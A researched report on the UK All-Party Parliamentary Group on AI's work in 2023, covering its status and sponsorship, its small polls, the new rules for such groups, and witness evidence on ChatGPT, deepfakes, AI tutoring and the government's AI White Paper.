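# The UK All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI and its response to generative and frontier AI in 2023

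## What the group is, who pays for it and how it worked in 2023

The All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) is an informal group of British MPs and peers with an interest in AI. It began work in January 2017. In 2023 its co-chairs were Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative MP, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer. Big Innovation Centre, a London organisation, ran its secretariat. That year the group heard evidence on ChatGPT, on the government's plans for regulating AI, and on the use of AI in boardrooms, schools and health care.

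All-party parliamentary groups (APPGs) are open to members of both Houses but have "no official status within Parliament", according to UK Parliament's *All-Party Parliamentary Groups*. A select committee, by contrast, is a formal committee of one House. It can summon witnesses, and by convention the government answers its reports. The two are easy to confuse because both hear evidence in parliamentary committee rooms with a politician in the chair. The Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards' *Guide to the Rules on All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2015), which applied until October 2023, therefore told groups not to present themselves in a way that could cause this confusion. It also required every APPG report to state on its cover that neither House had approved it.

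Metcalfe belonged to both APPG AI and the Commons Science and Technology Committee. When the committee questioned Microsoft, Google and BT on 22 February 2023, he began by declaring his APPG AI post as an interest. The committee's transcript, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), has numbered questions and was published by order of the House.

### The terms and events of 2023

Some of the vocabulary was new even to that committee. When Adrian Joseph, BT's chief data and AI officer, called for national investment in "LLMs", the acting chair asked, "Sorry, in what?" A large language model (LLM), such as the one ChatGPT runs on, is trained on very large amounts of text to produce and process language. Generative AI is a wider term that covers AI that produces text, images, audio or video. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers build many different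 applications on. "Frontier AI" was the government's term in 2023 for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the government published its White Paper, "A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation", with five principles for regulators to apply:

- safety, security and robustness
- transparency and explainability, to an appropriate degree
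- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress (people can challenge a harmful decision and obtain a remedy)

In April ministers announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the group in May that the taskforce would build domestic capability and help the UK lead on the models' safety and reliability. His speech is in APPG AI's *Industrial Policy & Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The AI Safety Summit followed at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

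### From evidence meeting to brief

Before each evidence meeting, the secretariat posted a short poll on Pavilion, its online platform for members. The meeting lasted ninety minutes in the early evening, and five or six invited speakers gave short statements. Afterwards the secretariat published a recording and a Parliamentary Brief. APPG AI's *Feedback on the AI White Paper* (2023), the brief of the June meeting, is typical. It contains the poll, six recommendations for policymakers, a summary of the speakers' arguments by the secretariat's rapporteur, George Farrer, and the statements themselves. Each argument therefore appears twice. Where the two versions differ, the speaker's own statement is the better evidence.

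The recommendations in the June brief are best read as the secretariat's summary of the evening. A select committee prints formal minutes with its report, so readers can see what its members agreed. The brief's table of contents lists no minutes, and nothing in its recommendations section suggests that the MPs and peers voted on them. Some of the group's records are also incomplete. APPG AI's *Feedback on the Government Response to the White Paper Consultation* (2024), from a meeting the following February, is labelled a "creative transcript", with a warning that it leaves points out.

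### How many people answered the polls

The briefs of May, June and September 2023 give poll results in percentages, without the number of respondents. Simple arithmetic suggests how small that number may have been. In June one question was whether the White Paper struck the right balance between risk and opportunity, and the four possible answers drew 18, 36, 18 and 29 per cent. (The sum is 101 because of rounding.) Suppose that 28 people replied. Five of 28 is 17.9 per cent, ten is 35.7 and eight is 28.6, which round to the printed figures, and 5 + 10 + 5 + 8 = 28. No smaller total reproduces all four percentages. One question from each of the three polls gives the following:

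| Poll | Printed percentages | Numbers of people that fit | Smallest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 57, 19, 14, 10 | 12, 4, 3, 2 | 21 |
| June | 18, 36, 18, 29 | 5, 10, 5, 8 | 28 |
| September | 52, 20, 16, 12 | 13, 5, 4, 3 | 25 |

The other questions in each poll fit the same totals. Every percentage printed for the September poll is a multiple of four, as it would be with 25 respondents. These totals are only inferred, since 42, 56 and 50 respondents would fit equally well.

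If the small totals are right, each respondent in June accounted for 3.6 percentage points, and a majority of 57 to 43 was 16 people against 12, so two people changing their minds would have produced a tie. Even a random sample of 28 would have a margin of error of about 18 points either way, and this sample was self-selected from a network that the group advertised to business leaders, investors and academics as well as politicians. One June question was also worded on the assumption that the White Paper's approach was "weak regulation". The polls are decent evidence that people who followed the group disagreed with one another, but they do not show what Parliament or the country thought.

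### The calendar

The APPG AI's programme of September 2023 contains all of the year's meetings below except the July seminar.

| Date | Subject |
|---|---|
| 23 January | AI in the boardroom |
| 13 March | Consumer intelligence and data analytics |
| 15 May | Industrial strategy for AI |
| 13 June | The AI White Paper |
| 5 July | Introductory seminar |
| 11 September | Generative AI in education |
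| 23 October | AI and the UN Sustainable Development Goals |
| 13 November | AI in health care and telehealth |

The same programme's focus areas range from voice recognition and the "semantic web" to facial recognition and cybersecurity, but include neither generative AI nor the safety of frontier models. This omission may mean little, because the list still mentions COVID-19 and seems not to have been revised for some time, and generative AI did get its own meeting in September. It is harder to explain why no scheduled meeting dealt with the summit, since one fell nine days before it opened and another eleven days after it closed. The select committee moved faster, questioning Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, on 8 November. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) lists Metcalfe among the members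 present.

### Two claims about the group's standing

In its programme, the APPG AI describes itself as "the permanent authoritative voice within UK Parliament" on all AI-related matters. The official rules don't support either adjective. After a general election, an APPG lapses within two months unless its members meet again, elect officers and register. The Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards states that APPGs are not official parliamentary bodies, and a compulsory cover notice on their reports attributes the views to the group alone. Read charitably, "permanent" means only that the group has kept to one subject since 2017, whereas a select committee moves to another subject when it finishes an inquiry. That continuity doesn't give the group authority to speak for Parliament.

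The second claim, made in all three briefs, is that "Parliament has appointed Big Innovation Centre as the Secretariat", but the group chose its own secretariat and neither House appointed it. Under the rules, a group that uses an outside secretariat must name it in the register, and the group's chair must make sure that the organisation follows the rules.

### Sponsors and witnesses

According to its programme, the group is funded by sponsorship and membership, without support from "the national budget, or tax payment". That seems inconsistent with its sponsorship by Innovate UK, the state's innovation agency. The APPG AI's July programme lists nine sponsors, including Deloitte, Ernst & Young, the British Standards Institution and the law firms CMS and Osborne Clarke. By September, BT, Cognizant, Duolingo and Hewlett Packard Enterprise had joined, bringing the total to thirteen. The brief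 of that month's meeting, APPG AI's *Democratising Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists fifteen.

The official register differs from the group's own lists. According to the copy on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence APPG* page, seven organisations paid Big Innovation Centre to act as secretariat in 2023. They include PwC, which is missing from the group's lists, but not AMI, Rialto, Innovate UK or the later arrivals. Groups had to register benefits only above £1,500 a year from one source, so those absent from the register could have contributed less than that or contributed later. Neither reason would explain why the group's lists omit PwC. The register shows no money going directly to the group.

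Each of the thirteen sponsors in the September programme had a seat on the group's thirteen-member Permanent Advisory Board, which met quarterly to "co-set strategy on topics" and to comment on the output. Three board members also gave evidence in 2023. Sulabh Soral of Deloitte spoke in June, and Edward Fu of Duolingo and Louis Halpern of AMI made up a third of the September panel. Zoe Webster of BT spoke in May, before BT appeared in the published sponsor lists. A company could therefore help to choose the group's subjects, testify on one of them, and pay the organisation that wrote up the testimony.

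Arrangements like this worried the Commons Committee on Standards. Its report *All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2023) repeated an earlier warning that APPGs could become "the next great parliamentary scandal", with commercial interests in effect buying access to politicians. The committee also called the groups a valuable part of how Parliament works. openDemocracy's *Calls for lobbying crackdown after we expose £13m ‘backdoor’ to MPs* reported £13m of outside funding for APPGs. Both publications concerned APPGs in general.

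The APPG AI can reasonably reply that it also heard from critics of government and industry. The June panel included Fran Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, and David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, who faulted the White Paper for overlooking the power of large technology companies. In September Rose Luckin of University College London warned against letting those companies dominate generative AI. Sponsorship clearly did not produce uniform views. The reply is weaker on the choice of subjects, because the board had a formal role in choosing them and the first three meetings of the year covered boardrooms, consumer data and industrial strategy.

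### Tighter rules, and the group today

The Committee on Standards had considered banning outside secretariats but found little support. Its new rules dealt with accountability instead. Each APPG must have exactly four officers, where previously there was no maximum, and must publish its income and spending every year. A group that receives more than £1,500 a year from outside must also produce an annual report, and its four officers are jointly responsible for compliance. Foreign governments may not provide or fund a secretariat.

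Ministers put the rules to the Commons on 19 July 2023, to take effect on 16 October (Hansard, *All-party Parliamentary Groups*, 2023). Some members thought them excessive. In Hansard's *All-party Parliamentary Groups Debate* (2023), the Conservative MP Tim Loughton predicted that they would deter useful groups, and Sir Peter Bottomley, a vice chair of the APPG AI, invited the minister to read pages 55 to 74 of the new guide and see how long it took. The Committee on Standards' *4th Report* (2025) later found that the MP Neil Shastri-Hurst had made inadequate checks on a sponsor of another APPG, so that a foreign government indirectly funded that group's secretariat, but it also criticised the rules as ambiguous.

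The limit on officers meant that the APPG AI, whose programme had listed seventeen, had to cut the number sharply. According to Parallel Parliament, fifteen people stopped being officers on 13 December 2023, and by late January 2024 the group had four.

Metcalfe has since left the Commons. The Labour MP Allison Gardner was co-chair by October 2024, when the APPG AI (2024) published a new brochure, and she still holds the post alongside Lord Clement-Jones. APPG AI's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also lists two vice-chairs, Dawn Butler MP and Lord Ranger of Northwood, who bring the group to its limit of four officers, and two "honorary" vice-chairs. Big Innovation Centre remains the secretariat. The brochure still describes it as "appointed by the UK Parliament" and now calls the group the "only permanent, authoritative voice" on AI in Parliament.

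The advisory board has changed more. Deloitte keeps its seat, and the new members are Meta, David Leslie, and two organisations that work on the risks of advanced AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Future of Life Institute. Generative AI and AI safety are on the current list of topics, and the agenda for the first meeting of 2026 included how to evaluate and align increasingly general AI systems.

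## What witnesses said about ChatGPT and generative AI

Four of the five witnesses at a meeting nominally about consumer data on 13 March 2023 mentioned ChatGPT, according to the transcripts in Big Innovation Centre's *Big Brother or Big Benefit?* (2023). Two of them disagreed about whether Britain could build something comparable.

Tom Nixon worked for Faculty, an AI company that had announced a partnership with OpenAI that day. He said Britain had been too slow to compete in cloud computing and risked the same failure with LLMs. Britain lacked American venture capital but had very good data, he said, so he proposed training a "sovereign" model on the national archives, the British Library and the country's scientific publications. The government could use the model for sensitive work, and British firms could export similar ones.

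Vili Lehdonvirta of the Oxford Internet Institute thought the obstacle was hardware. A single graphics processor would take about 288 years to train ChatGPT. OpenAI had reportedly used 10,000 at once, which by simple division cuts the time to ten or eleven days. He said that in Britain only Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres had that many processors. France had closed its first state-backed cloud in 2020 after poor take-up, and its replacement, like Germany's, relied on Google and Microsoft. Lehdonvirta's working hypothesis was that no medium-sized state could sustain this infrastructure alone. If so, Britain would have to share the cost with countries such as France and Germany, or depend on American companies and manage the politics. This is a serious objection to Nixon's plan, since good archives are of little use without the machines to train a model on them.

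### May: how much attention LLMs deserved

At the meeting on industrial strategy on 15 May, Baroness Shields, a former minister for internet safety who ran the drug-discovery company BenevolentAI, argued that LLMs should be among Britain's top foreign policy concerns. According to APPG AI's transcript, she said they would "completely upend our world in the very near term" because anyone who could ask a question could use them. She added that developers could not explain some of their LLMs' behaviour, that a few corporations controlled the computing power needed to train them, and that governments were "entirely out of the loop".

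Shields anticipated the objection that free, open-source models would break this concentration. A leaked Google memo had just argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over such models. She answered that an open model is still expensive to deploy, and that infrastructure costs tend to create a natural monopoly.

"Out of the loop" described governments fairly as builders of AI, but less fairly as regulators. Shields herself mentioned the EU's draft AI Act, investigations of ChatGPT in Germany, Italy and Canada, and a review by Britain's competition watchdog. Viscount Camrose had told the same meeting about plans to spend up to £900 million on a supercomputer and a research computing facility.

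Jeremy Silver, who ran the innovation agency Digital Catapult, agreed that LLMs were disrupting some industries almost daily. He called the mood a "moral panic" that was "absolutely justified", but he thought there was still "a little bit of time" and worried that the panic was drawing attention away from other problems. Britain ranked third in the world for AI publications and had strong young companies, yet fewer than 5 per cent of those companies served sectors such as manufacturing, aerospace, defence and the creative industries. Investors preferred financial technology, consumer products and digital health, where returns came sooner. Older firms often had data that wasn't ready to use and didn't know where to begin. Silver praised BridgeAI, a £100 million government programme to help them. Digital Catapult was one of the bodies delivering the programme, so he had an interest in it.

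Priya Lakhani, whose company CENTURY Tech sells AI learning tools, was more concerned with workers and pupils. She said the question was "when, rather than if" AI would disrupt the jobs market, and cited IBM's pause in hiring for roles that AI might fill. She wanted incentives for large technology companies to train more apprentices. About a third would leave within three years, she said, and start-ups could then hire them with experience. She also wanted a review of the national curriculum and a national programme to teach people how AI works, because she considered such teaching the only real protection against deepfakes.

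The other two witnesses dealt with legal responsibility. Vivienne Artz, who chaired a data committee for the financial services industry, argued that much of the supposed AI problem was a failure to obey existing law. For example, she said, a company that uses AI to breach copyright has still breached copyright. She thought only new risks required new thinking, and that extra layers of rules would burden small firms most.

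Zoe Webster of BT, who also wanted the White Paper's principles put on a statutory footing, described a problem that existing law might not settle. A company that builds its services on another company's model can lose access to it overnight if a regulator objects or the supplier withdraws it. If the model causes harm, the company using it seems to carry the risk, although only the supplier knows how it was made. Webster therefore wanted standards for suppliers too. BT bought such models and would have benefited from these standards, but her argument applies to any business in that position.

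The secretariat's seven recommendations included a common regulatory framework, tax breaks and grants for AI start-ups, international standards and more AI education. None addressed Webster's point about liability. In another recommendation, the secretariat garbled Lakhani's evidence. She had suggested that AI companies share live data so that ministers could see whether policies were working, but the secretariat proposed this as a solution to the shortage of AI talent.

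In the poll before the meeting, 33 per cent of respondents chose bias and discrimination as the main risk of AI in industry, and 29 per cent chose job losses. Another 24 per cent chose ethical concerns, 10 per cent privacy and security, and 5 per cent the difficulty of understanding AI systems. Disinformation and loss of control over AI were not among the five options, so the poll could not measure concern about them. Policy and regulation was the top priority for 57 per cent of respondents, and private investment for 19 per cent.

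### July: deepfakes and the coming elections

The seminar on 5 July introduced parliamentarians to AI. The only record is Big Innovation Centre's summary notes, *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, so the wording may not be the speakers' own.

Daniel Hulme, chief executive of the AI company Satalia, defined intelligence as "goal directed adaptive behaviour" and sorted AI by what people use it for:

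- task automation, which takes over repetitive work
- content generation
- human representation, in which an LLM imitates how people think
- insight extraction, which finds patterns in data
- complex decision-making
- human augmentation, such as exoskeletons and digital doubles

He rated complex decision-making the best value for money. He said that companies tend to assume more insight leads to better decisions, but that people are bad at making decisions. ChatGPT accounts for only part of this list, which gives some support to Silver's complaint that people were talking about little else.

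Henry Ajder, a specialist in deepfakes, said a Microsoft system could clone a voice from three seconds of audio. He considered non-consensual pornography the most serious abuse and said women were its main victims. He also described a fake video in which President Zelensky told Ukrainian troops to surrender, and a fake picture of the Pentagon on fire that briefly moved American share prices. He said deepfakes also made it easier to dismiss real recordings as fake.

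According to Ajder's notes, ChatGPT gained "1 million users in 2 months", whereas Shields had said 100 million. Shields was much closer, as analysts at the bank UBS estimated 100 million monthly users for January 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced the first million users five days after the release, so the notes probably combine the two milestones.

Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, said personalised election disinformation was the biggest immediate danger. Britain and the United States were both approaching elections, and AI could mass-produce falsehoods tailored to each voter.

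The evidence from 2024 doesn't support fear on that scale. Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, in *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), counted only 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), found no intent to deceive in half of their cases from around the world, and argued that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Both counts rely on material that became public, so they might miss messages written for individual voters.

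*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), an experiment by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, addresses Wooldridge's point more directly. GPT-4 wrote political messages for more than 8,000 people and tailored some of them to the reader. The messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones were no more so on average than the rest. This is evidence against personalisation being the main danger, at least for single messages from a model of that generation. The result could be different for long conversations with a stronger model.

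Ajder's warning about real evidence came true in August 2024, when Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated.

### September: tutors, cheating and dependence

On 11 September the group took evidence on education. Edward Fu of the language-learning company Duolingo based his evidence on a 1984 paper by the American psychologist Benjamin Bloom. Bloom reported that one-to-one tutoring raised pupils' results by two "sigma", or standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. On a normal curve, a gain of two would lift an average pupil above about 98 per cent of an ordinary class. Fu said homework raised results by only 0.3 standard deviations. A footnote in APPG AI's brief wrongly explains sigma as the symbol for a sum.

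Bloom called his finding a problem because no country could afford a private tutor for every child. Fu said that AI now made it possible to solve this at scale, though he admitted that neither Duolingo nor anyone else had done so. He overstated one detail when he said that even the weakest tutored pupils reached the 90th percentile. If every pupil gained exactly two standard deviations, those who started in roughly the bottom quarter would still fall short of it.

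Ajder, giving evidence again, told teachers not to trust software that claims to detect AI-written text. He said that OpenAI's own detector had an accuracy rate of 26 per cent and that the company had withdrawn it. According to OpenAI, 26 per cent was the share of AI-written text that the tool caught, and it also wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing. At those rates, if a teacher checked 100 essays, 20 of them written by AI, the detector would flag about five of the 20 and about seven of the other 80, so most of the flagged students would have written their own essays. Ajder suggested changing assessment instead, with more discussion between teacher and student, although he accepted that few institutions could afford to do this the way Oxford and Cambridge do.

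Rose Luckin of University College London, who had worked on AI in education for thirty years, believed that it could make schooling more equal if teachers and pupils had the skills to use it. She preferred local partnerships between companies, schools and community groups because putting AI literacy into the curriculum would "take ages". According to the rapporteur's summary, she warned against the "domination" of generative AI by large technology companies. In her own, milder statement, she said that Britain had regulated social media badly and should not get "sucked into" the profits that companies could make from AI.

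The other three witnesses were blunter about corporate power:

- **Louis Halpern**, chairman of the AI company Ami, feared that only big companies would benefit from people's data. He proposed a "National AI Service" to give every citizen a small language model, which would be cheap to run and which schools could load with their own textbooks.
- **Andrew Rogoyski** of the University of Surrey warned that students could come to depend on overseas companies, some of which might not share British values.
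- **Matthew Mayes** of A-dapt, which makes video lessons that respond to a pupil's facial expression, told ministers not to rely on Silicon Valley and praised France for funding trials across whole regions. The EU has since banned AI that infers emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

Halpern and Mayes each described something close to what their own companies sold. Rogoyski, who had less of a commercial interest, raised the question that matters most for Fu's claim. He said students' work would improve, but it was unclear whether they would understand their subjects better or just become good at using AI.

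The eight recommendations included a national AI literacy curriculum, teacher training, wider use of "proven" AI products and an expert taskforce at the Department for Education. They did not cover Ajder's main points, detection and assessment, and they included the curriculum route that Luckin thought too slow. In the poll, 52 per cent chose personalised learning as the most important use of generative AI. Respondents split 48 to 52 on whether generative AI would eventually reduce teachers to assistants of online tools. The most common choices for greatest danger were unequal access (36 per cent) and computers' inability to notice child welfare problems (32 per cent).

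### What the tutoring trials found

Randomised trials published in 2026 provide early evidence on the questions Fu and Rogoyski raised. In the most encouraging trial, Google and its partner Fab AI assigned 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone either to normal teaching or to eight weeks in which teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning in half of their lessons. Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI, according to the LearnLM Team and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* and an independent review, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026).

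Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. This implies that a typical year there is worth only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations, so the gain is smaller than it sounds. Google was also testing its own product. The strongest pupils gained most, according to The Context's *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (2026), which counts against Luckin's hope that AI would make education more equal.

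*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Some pupils in remedial mathematics used Khan Academy with its AI tutor, which the researchers had set to coach them without giving answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as Khan Academy achieves without AI. Nearly all pupils tried the tutor, but the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and many messages were just answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. The AI tutor mostly waited for a question, whereas a human tutor can notice that a child is stuck and step in.

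Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) found in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* that access to an AI tutor at a large American university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course. Students also participated much less in the course's online activities. The grade result is less certain than it looks, because only 30 instructors took part and the fall across all courses was a statistically weak 0.29 standard deviations, as they report in a conference version, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*.

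On a normal curve, these effects would move an average student to the following positions:

| Evidence | Effect (standard deviations) | New percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom's claim for human tutors | +2.0 | 98th |
| Sierra Leone (*Teaching with Gemini*) | +0.26 | 60th |
| Tennessee (Oreopoulos and Low) | +0.06 to +0.08 | 52nd to 53rd |
| US university (Liu and colleagues) | −0.37 | 36th |

The best of the three trials produced about an eighth of Bloom's effect. Bloom's figure is a poor benchmark, though, because human tutors rarely come near it either. Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan pooled 96 randomised studies in *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (2020) and found an average gain of 0.37 standard deviations. The Sierra Leone result is respectable by that standard, and Fu was wrong more about how much any tutoring can do than about AI.

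Later research supports Rogoyski's doubt. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) concluded that pupils do better with AI help, but results are mixed once it is taken away. Design seems to explain part of the variation. Tools that lead students through the reasoning look more promising than general chatbots, and Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, report gains from AI that instructors had designed.

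Little of this evidence is British. Eedi, which sells AI learning tools, reports that human-supervised AI tutoring beat human-only support in five British secondary school classrooms in 2025, but it calls the study exploratory. Larger trials are due in England in spring and summer 2027, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies*. One will test Gemini's Guided Learning on Year 9 mathematics homework in up to 51 schools, and another will compare guided and standard chatbots with revision that uses no AI.

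## The dispute over the AI White Paper

On 13 June 2023, eight days before the public consultation closed, the group discussed the government's plan for regulating AI. The witnesses broadly accepted the plan's aims but disagreed about whether it could work without new law, new powers and more money.

### How the plan would work

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) assigned AI regulation to existing regulators. Each would apply the five principles in its own field, mainly by issuing guidance, and regulators with overlapping fields would be encouraged to issue joint guidance. Ministers rejected a new AI regulator because they thought it would cause confusion and interfere with the work of the existing expert regulators.

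The AI White Paper proposed regulating uses of AI rather than the technology itself. For example, software that spots scratches on machinery is low-risk even in critical infrastructure, and a clothing shop's chatbot needs less scrutiny than a similar one that helps to diagnose patients.

The White Paper defines AI by its adaptivity and autonomy. An adaptive system has learned patterns from data, which can make its reasoning hard to explain. An autonomous system can act without a person's continuing control, which can make it hard to decide who is responsible. In June, Daniel Hulme of Satalia welcomed the link to adaptation but said that most of what industry does with AI isn't adaptive, apparently meaning that it doesn't keep learning once in use. The government's definition also covers systems trained only once.

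A central team in Whitehall would keep a register of AI risks, look for gaps between regulators, check whether the system was working and help companies understand the rules.

At first the principles would have no legal force. The government expected to give regulators a duty to have "due regard" to them "when parliamentary time allows", unless monitoring showed that regulators were applying them well enough without one. Under the duty, a regulator would have to show that it had considered the principles, but could still decide that its field needed no action. People harmed by AI would gain no new rights or routes to redress in the first stage.

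### The case for the government's approach

Viscount Camrose had defended the plan to the group in May. According to the transcript in Big Innovation Centre's *Industrial Policy & Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he described it as layers, with existing law at the bottom, then the principles, then the central risk functions, and international work on top. He said "light touch" was not a fair description, and that the government wanted to avoid moving too fast and making arrangements it "might later come to regret".

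Whether the phrase was fair depends on whether one counts existing law or only what the White Paper added. Existing law, such as the Equality Act, already puts real obligations on companies that use AI. The White Paper's additions were light, since ministers proposed no immediate legislation and regulators were to rely on "the powers and resources available to them".

In June, Sulabh Soral, a machine-learning engineer at Deloitte, supported the plan because he saw AI as a software tool whose risks depend on its use. He thought countries needed similar rules for AI that affects customers, since companies sell across borders, but saw less need for them when scientists use AI to find stronger materials. He said Britain suited this approach because it already had good regulators and the rule of law. He feared that "hard regulation" would lead to regulatory capture, in which big companies bend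 the rules to their own advantage. He also wanted ministers to count the economic growth lost when rules hold back useful AI.

According to Big Innovation Centre's notes, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge praised the sector-based approach in July, commending the government for asking legal and medical regulators to examine their areas and "legislate accordingly". Regulators cannot pass laws, and ministers were mainly asking them for guidance, so either Wooldridge or the note-taker made the plan sound stronger than it was.

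### Roger Taylor: right aims, wrong plan

Roger Taylor, who advised Accenture on responsible AI, had chaired Ofqual, the exams regulator, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which advised the government on AI. He agreed with the White Paper's principles, with letting sector regulators lead and with not rushing into legislation. But he told the June meeting that it was not "a credible plan", and grouped his reasons under money, mechanisms and motivation.

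The concern about money reflected the amount of work involved. Regulators would have to decide what fairness, transparency and the other principles meant for a very large number of AI uses. Their answers would have to be consistent with one another and compatible with foreign rules, or companies would not bother with Britain. Taylor called this "a management nightmare" and thought it "hopelessly optimistic" to expect generalist civil servants to coordinate it.

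On mechanisms, Taylor argued that regulation works when people know whether they are complying. Technical standards can tell a company what to measure, but someone must still judge whether the result is acceptable. A recruitment firm might find that its software rejects slightly more women than men, but not know how large a difference the regulator would tolerate. Taylor saw nothing in the White Paper that would answer such questions by the time the system began. He said data protection law had already caused similar confusion over concepts such as anonymity and automated decision-making.

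Regulators could not work out the rules without help from industry, but industry had the most to lose by helping. In a regulatory "sandbox", companies develop new products with regulators' advice or supervision. Taylor said that companies had to reveal their secrets and hope the regulator approved, so most would rather stay unnoticed in the middle of the pack.

He concluded that the plan was "worse than useless" because a regulator with a new obligation and too little money would do the job badly, and companies would waste effort on unclear rules. The more responsible companies would hold back out of fear, leaving the way clear for less responsible ones. This is a good argument against imposing a duty on regulators without funding it. It applies less to the first stage of the plan, because guidance with no legal force gives a careful company less reason to hold back.

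Taylor was less convincing on the remedy, and admitted he didn't know the answer. He suggested that ministers press companies to propose their own rules as a starting point, for instance on how to evaluate LLMs, which would leave developers drafting the tests for their own products.

### Did regulators need a legal duty?

David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute complained that the White Paper treated five very different principles alike. Regulators can enforce fairness through the Equality Act and the Human Rights Act, and they can draw on many safety laws. He said that transparency, accountability and redress had no such basis in statute.

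That goes slightly too far, because data protection law requires some openness about automated decisions and people can sue for some kinds of harm. But data protection law covers only personal data, and the UK government itself was unsure how well consumer law and the law of civil wrongs would protect users of AI products. Leslie was therefore right that regulators would find some principles much harder to apply than others.

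Leslie also cited a new survey by his own institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute. When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 62 per cent of respondents chose laws that prohibit certain uses and guide the rest. He described this as two thirds of the public asking for regulation. But the question was about reassurance, so the answers don't show how many people would still want such laws if the laws slowed down useful products.

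Zoe Webster of BT had argued in May that a statutory footing would "give teeth" to the principles without discouraging innovation. Soral supported the plan but reported similar doubts among Deloitte's specialists in risk and regulation. They pointed out that regulators have different charters and targets, and thought the regulators could not coordinate without a statutory obligation. Some regulators had also told the government that they lacked the statutory basis to consider the principles.

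The regulators' own concern is the best reason for a duty, since a public body that exceeds its powers can lose in court. The coordination argument is weaker because two regulators could have due regard to fairness and still disagree about what it requires. They would also need joint guidance or someone to settle the difference.

### Who would cover the gaps?

Fran Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, set three tests for the plan, which she called coverage, capability and criticality. On coverage, she said that the Financial Conduct Authority could apply the principles if a bank used AI to assess a loan application, but that if an employer used it to sort job applicants, no regulator for that field was responsible for making sure that the system was safe and fair. A rejected job applicant might turn to equality or data protection law, but Bennett said that both were weakly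 enforced, and that a bill then before Parliament would dilute the protections on automated decisions.

The government gave a partial answer in a White Paper case study about a fictional recruitment company whose software shortlists candidates. Ministers would encourage the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate to write joint guidance for such companies. But the inspectorate deals with agencies, so the guidance would help less when an employer runs the software itself. It also would not give applicants a new place to complain. Taylor mentioned the same proposal and said the government had not recognised how difficult it would be to define fairness in recruitment.

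The Institute of Directors wanted a dedicated AI regulator. In written evidence that APPG AI printed with the June transcripts, the institute's expert group said that a "patchwork" of regulators would confuse businesses and unfairly burden them. The group also wanted the body monitoring risks to be independent of the government of the day. The group was wrong to say that the government largely disregarded hypothetical harms, because the central team's remit included unlikely but catastrophic risks.

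Ministers and the Institute both worried about confusion, with good reason. A new regulator for all AI would overlap with the Financial Conduct Authority and the medicines regulator. But Bennett's job applicant would get little help if AI were left entirely to existing bodies. A new regulator covering only what existing bodies did not would avoid much of the overlap, but neither side proposed one.

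### Who would have the powers and the money?

Bennett's second test, capability, concerned what regulators could do. A regulator will probably need a technical audit to check whether an AI system is reliable, and not every regulator can make a company open up its system. She said only a few regulators had strong digital expertise.

The government didn't really dispute this. Its own research had found gaps in many regulators' technical expertise and capacity, and it was considering a shared pool of experts. Antony Walker, deputy chief executive of the trade body techUK, wanted ministers to release money immediately for both regulators and the central team, and to decide what the advisory bodies and the new Foundation Model Taskforce were for. Critics and supporters agreed most closely on money, and no witness argued that regulators could manage with what they had.

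### Should the law apply to developers of foundation models?

The White Paper appeared in the same month as GPT-4 and four months after ChatGPT. Walker said it had come "either too late or too early". He agreed with sharing the work among many regulators, but said everyone kept returning to whether foundation models needed harder rules, and on this the White Paper was "behind the debate already". The remark carries some weight because techUK represents technology companies, though Walker did not say what the rules should be.

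The UK government considered it "premature" to act because it feared holding back innovation and adoption. It also said that making developers responsible for too much of what other companies did with their models would hamper innovation. Yet it conceded that LLMs were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, and that a defect in one model could quickly affect every product built on it. This is a serious difficulty for a plan that regulates AI by its uses, because a health regulator and a financial regulator might each find the same fault in products they oversee without either being able to make the developer fix it.

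Bennett therefore wanted oversight to begin earlier, with the companies that develop the models, and she wanted a way to divide liability along the supply chain. Her third test, criticality, was about timing. The government expected to take at least a year to set up the first version of its system. She thought this would normally be reasonable, but companies were already putting general-purpose AI into search engines and office software, and delay would make it harder to regulate.

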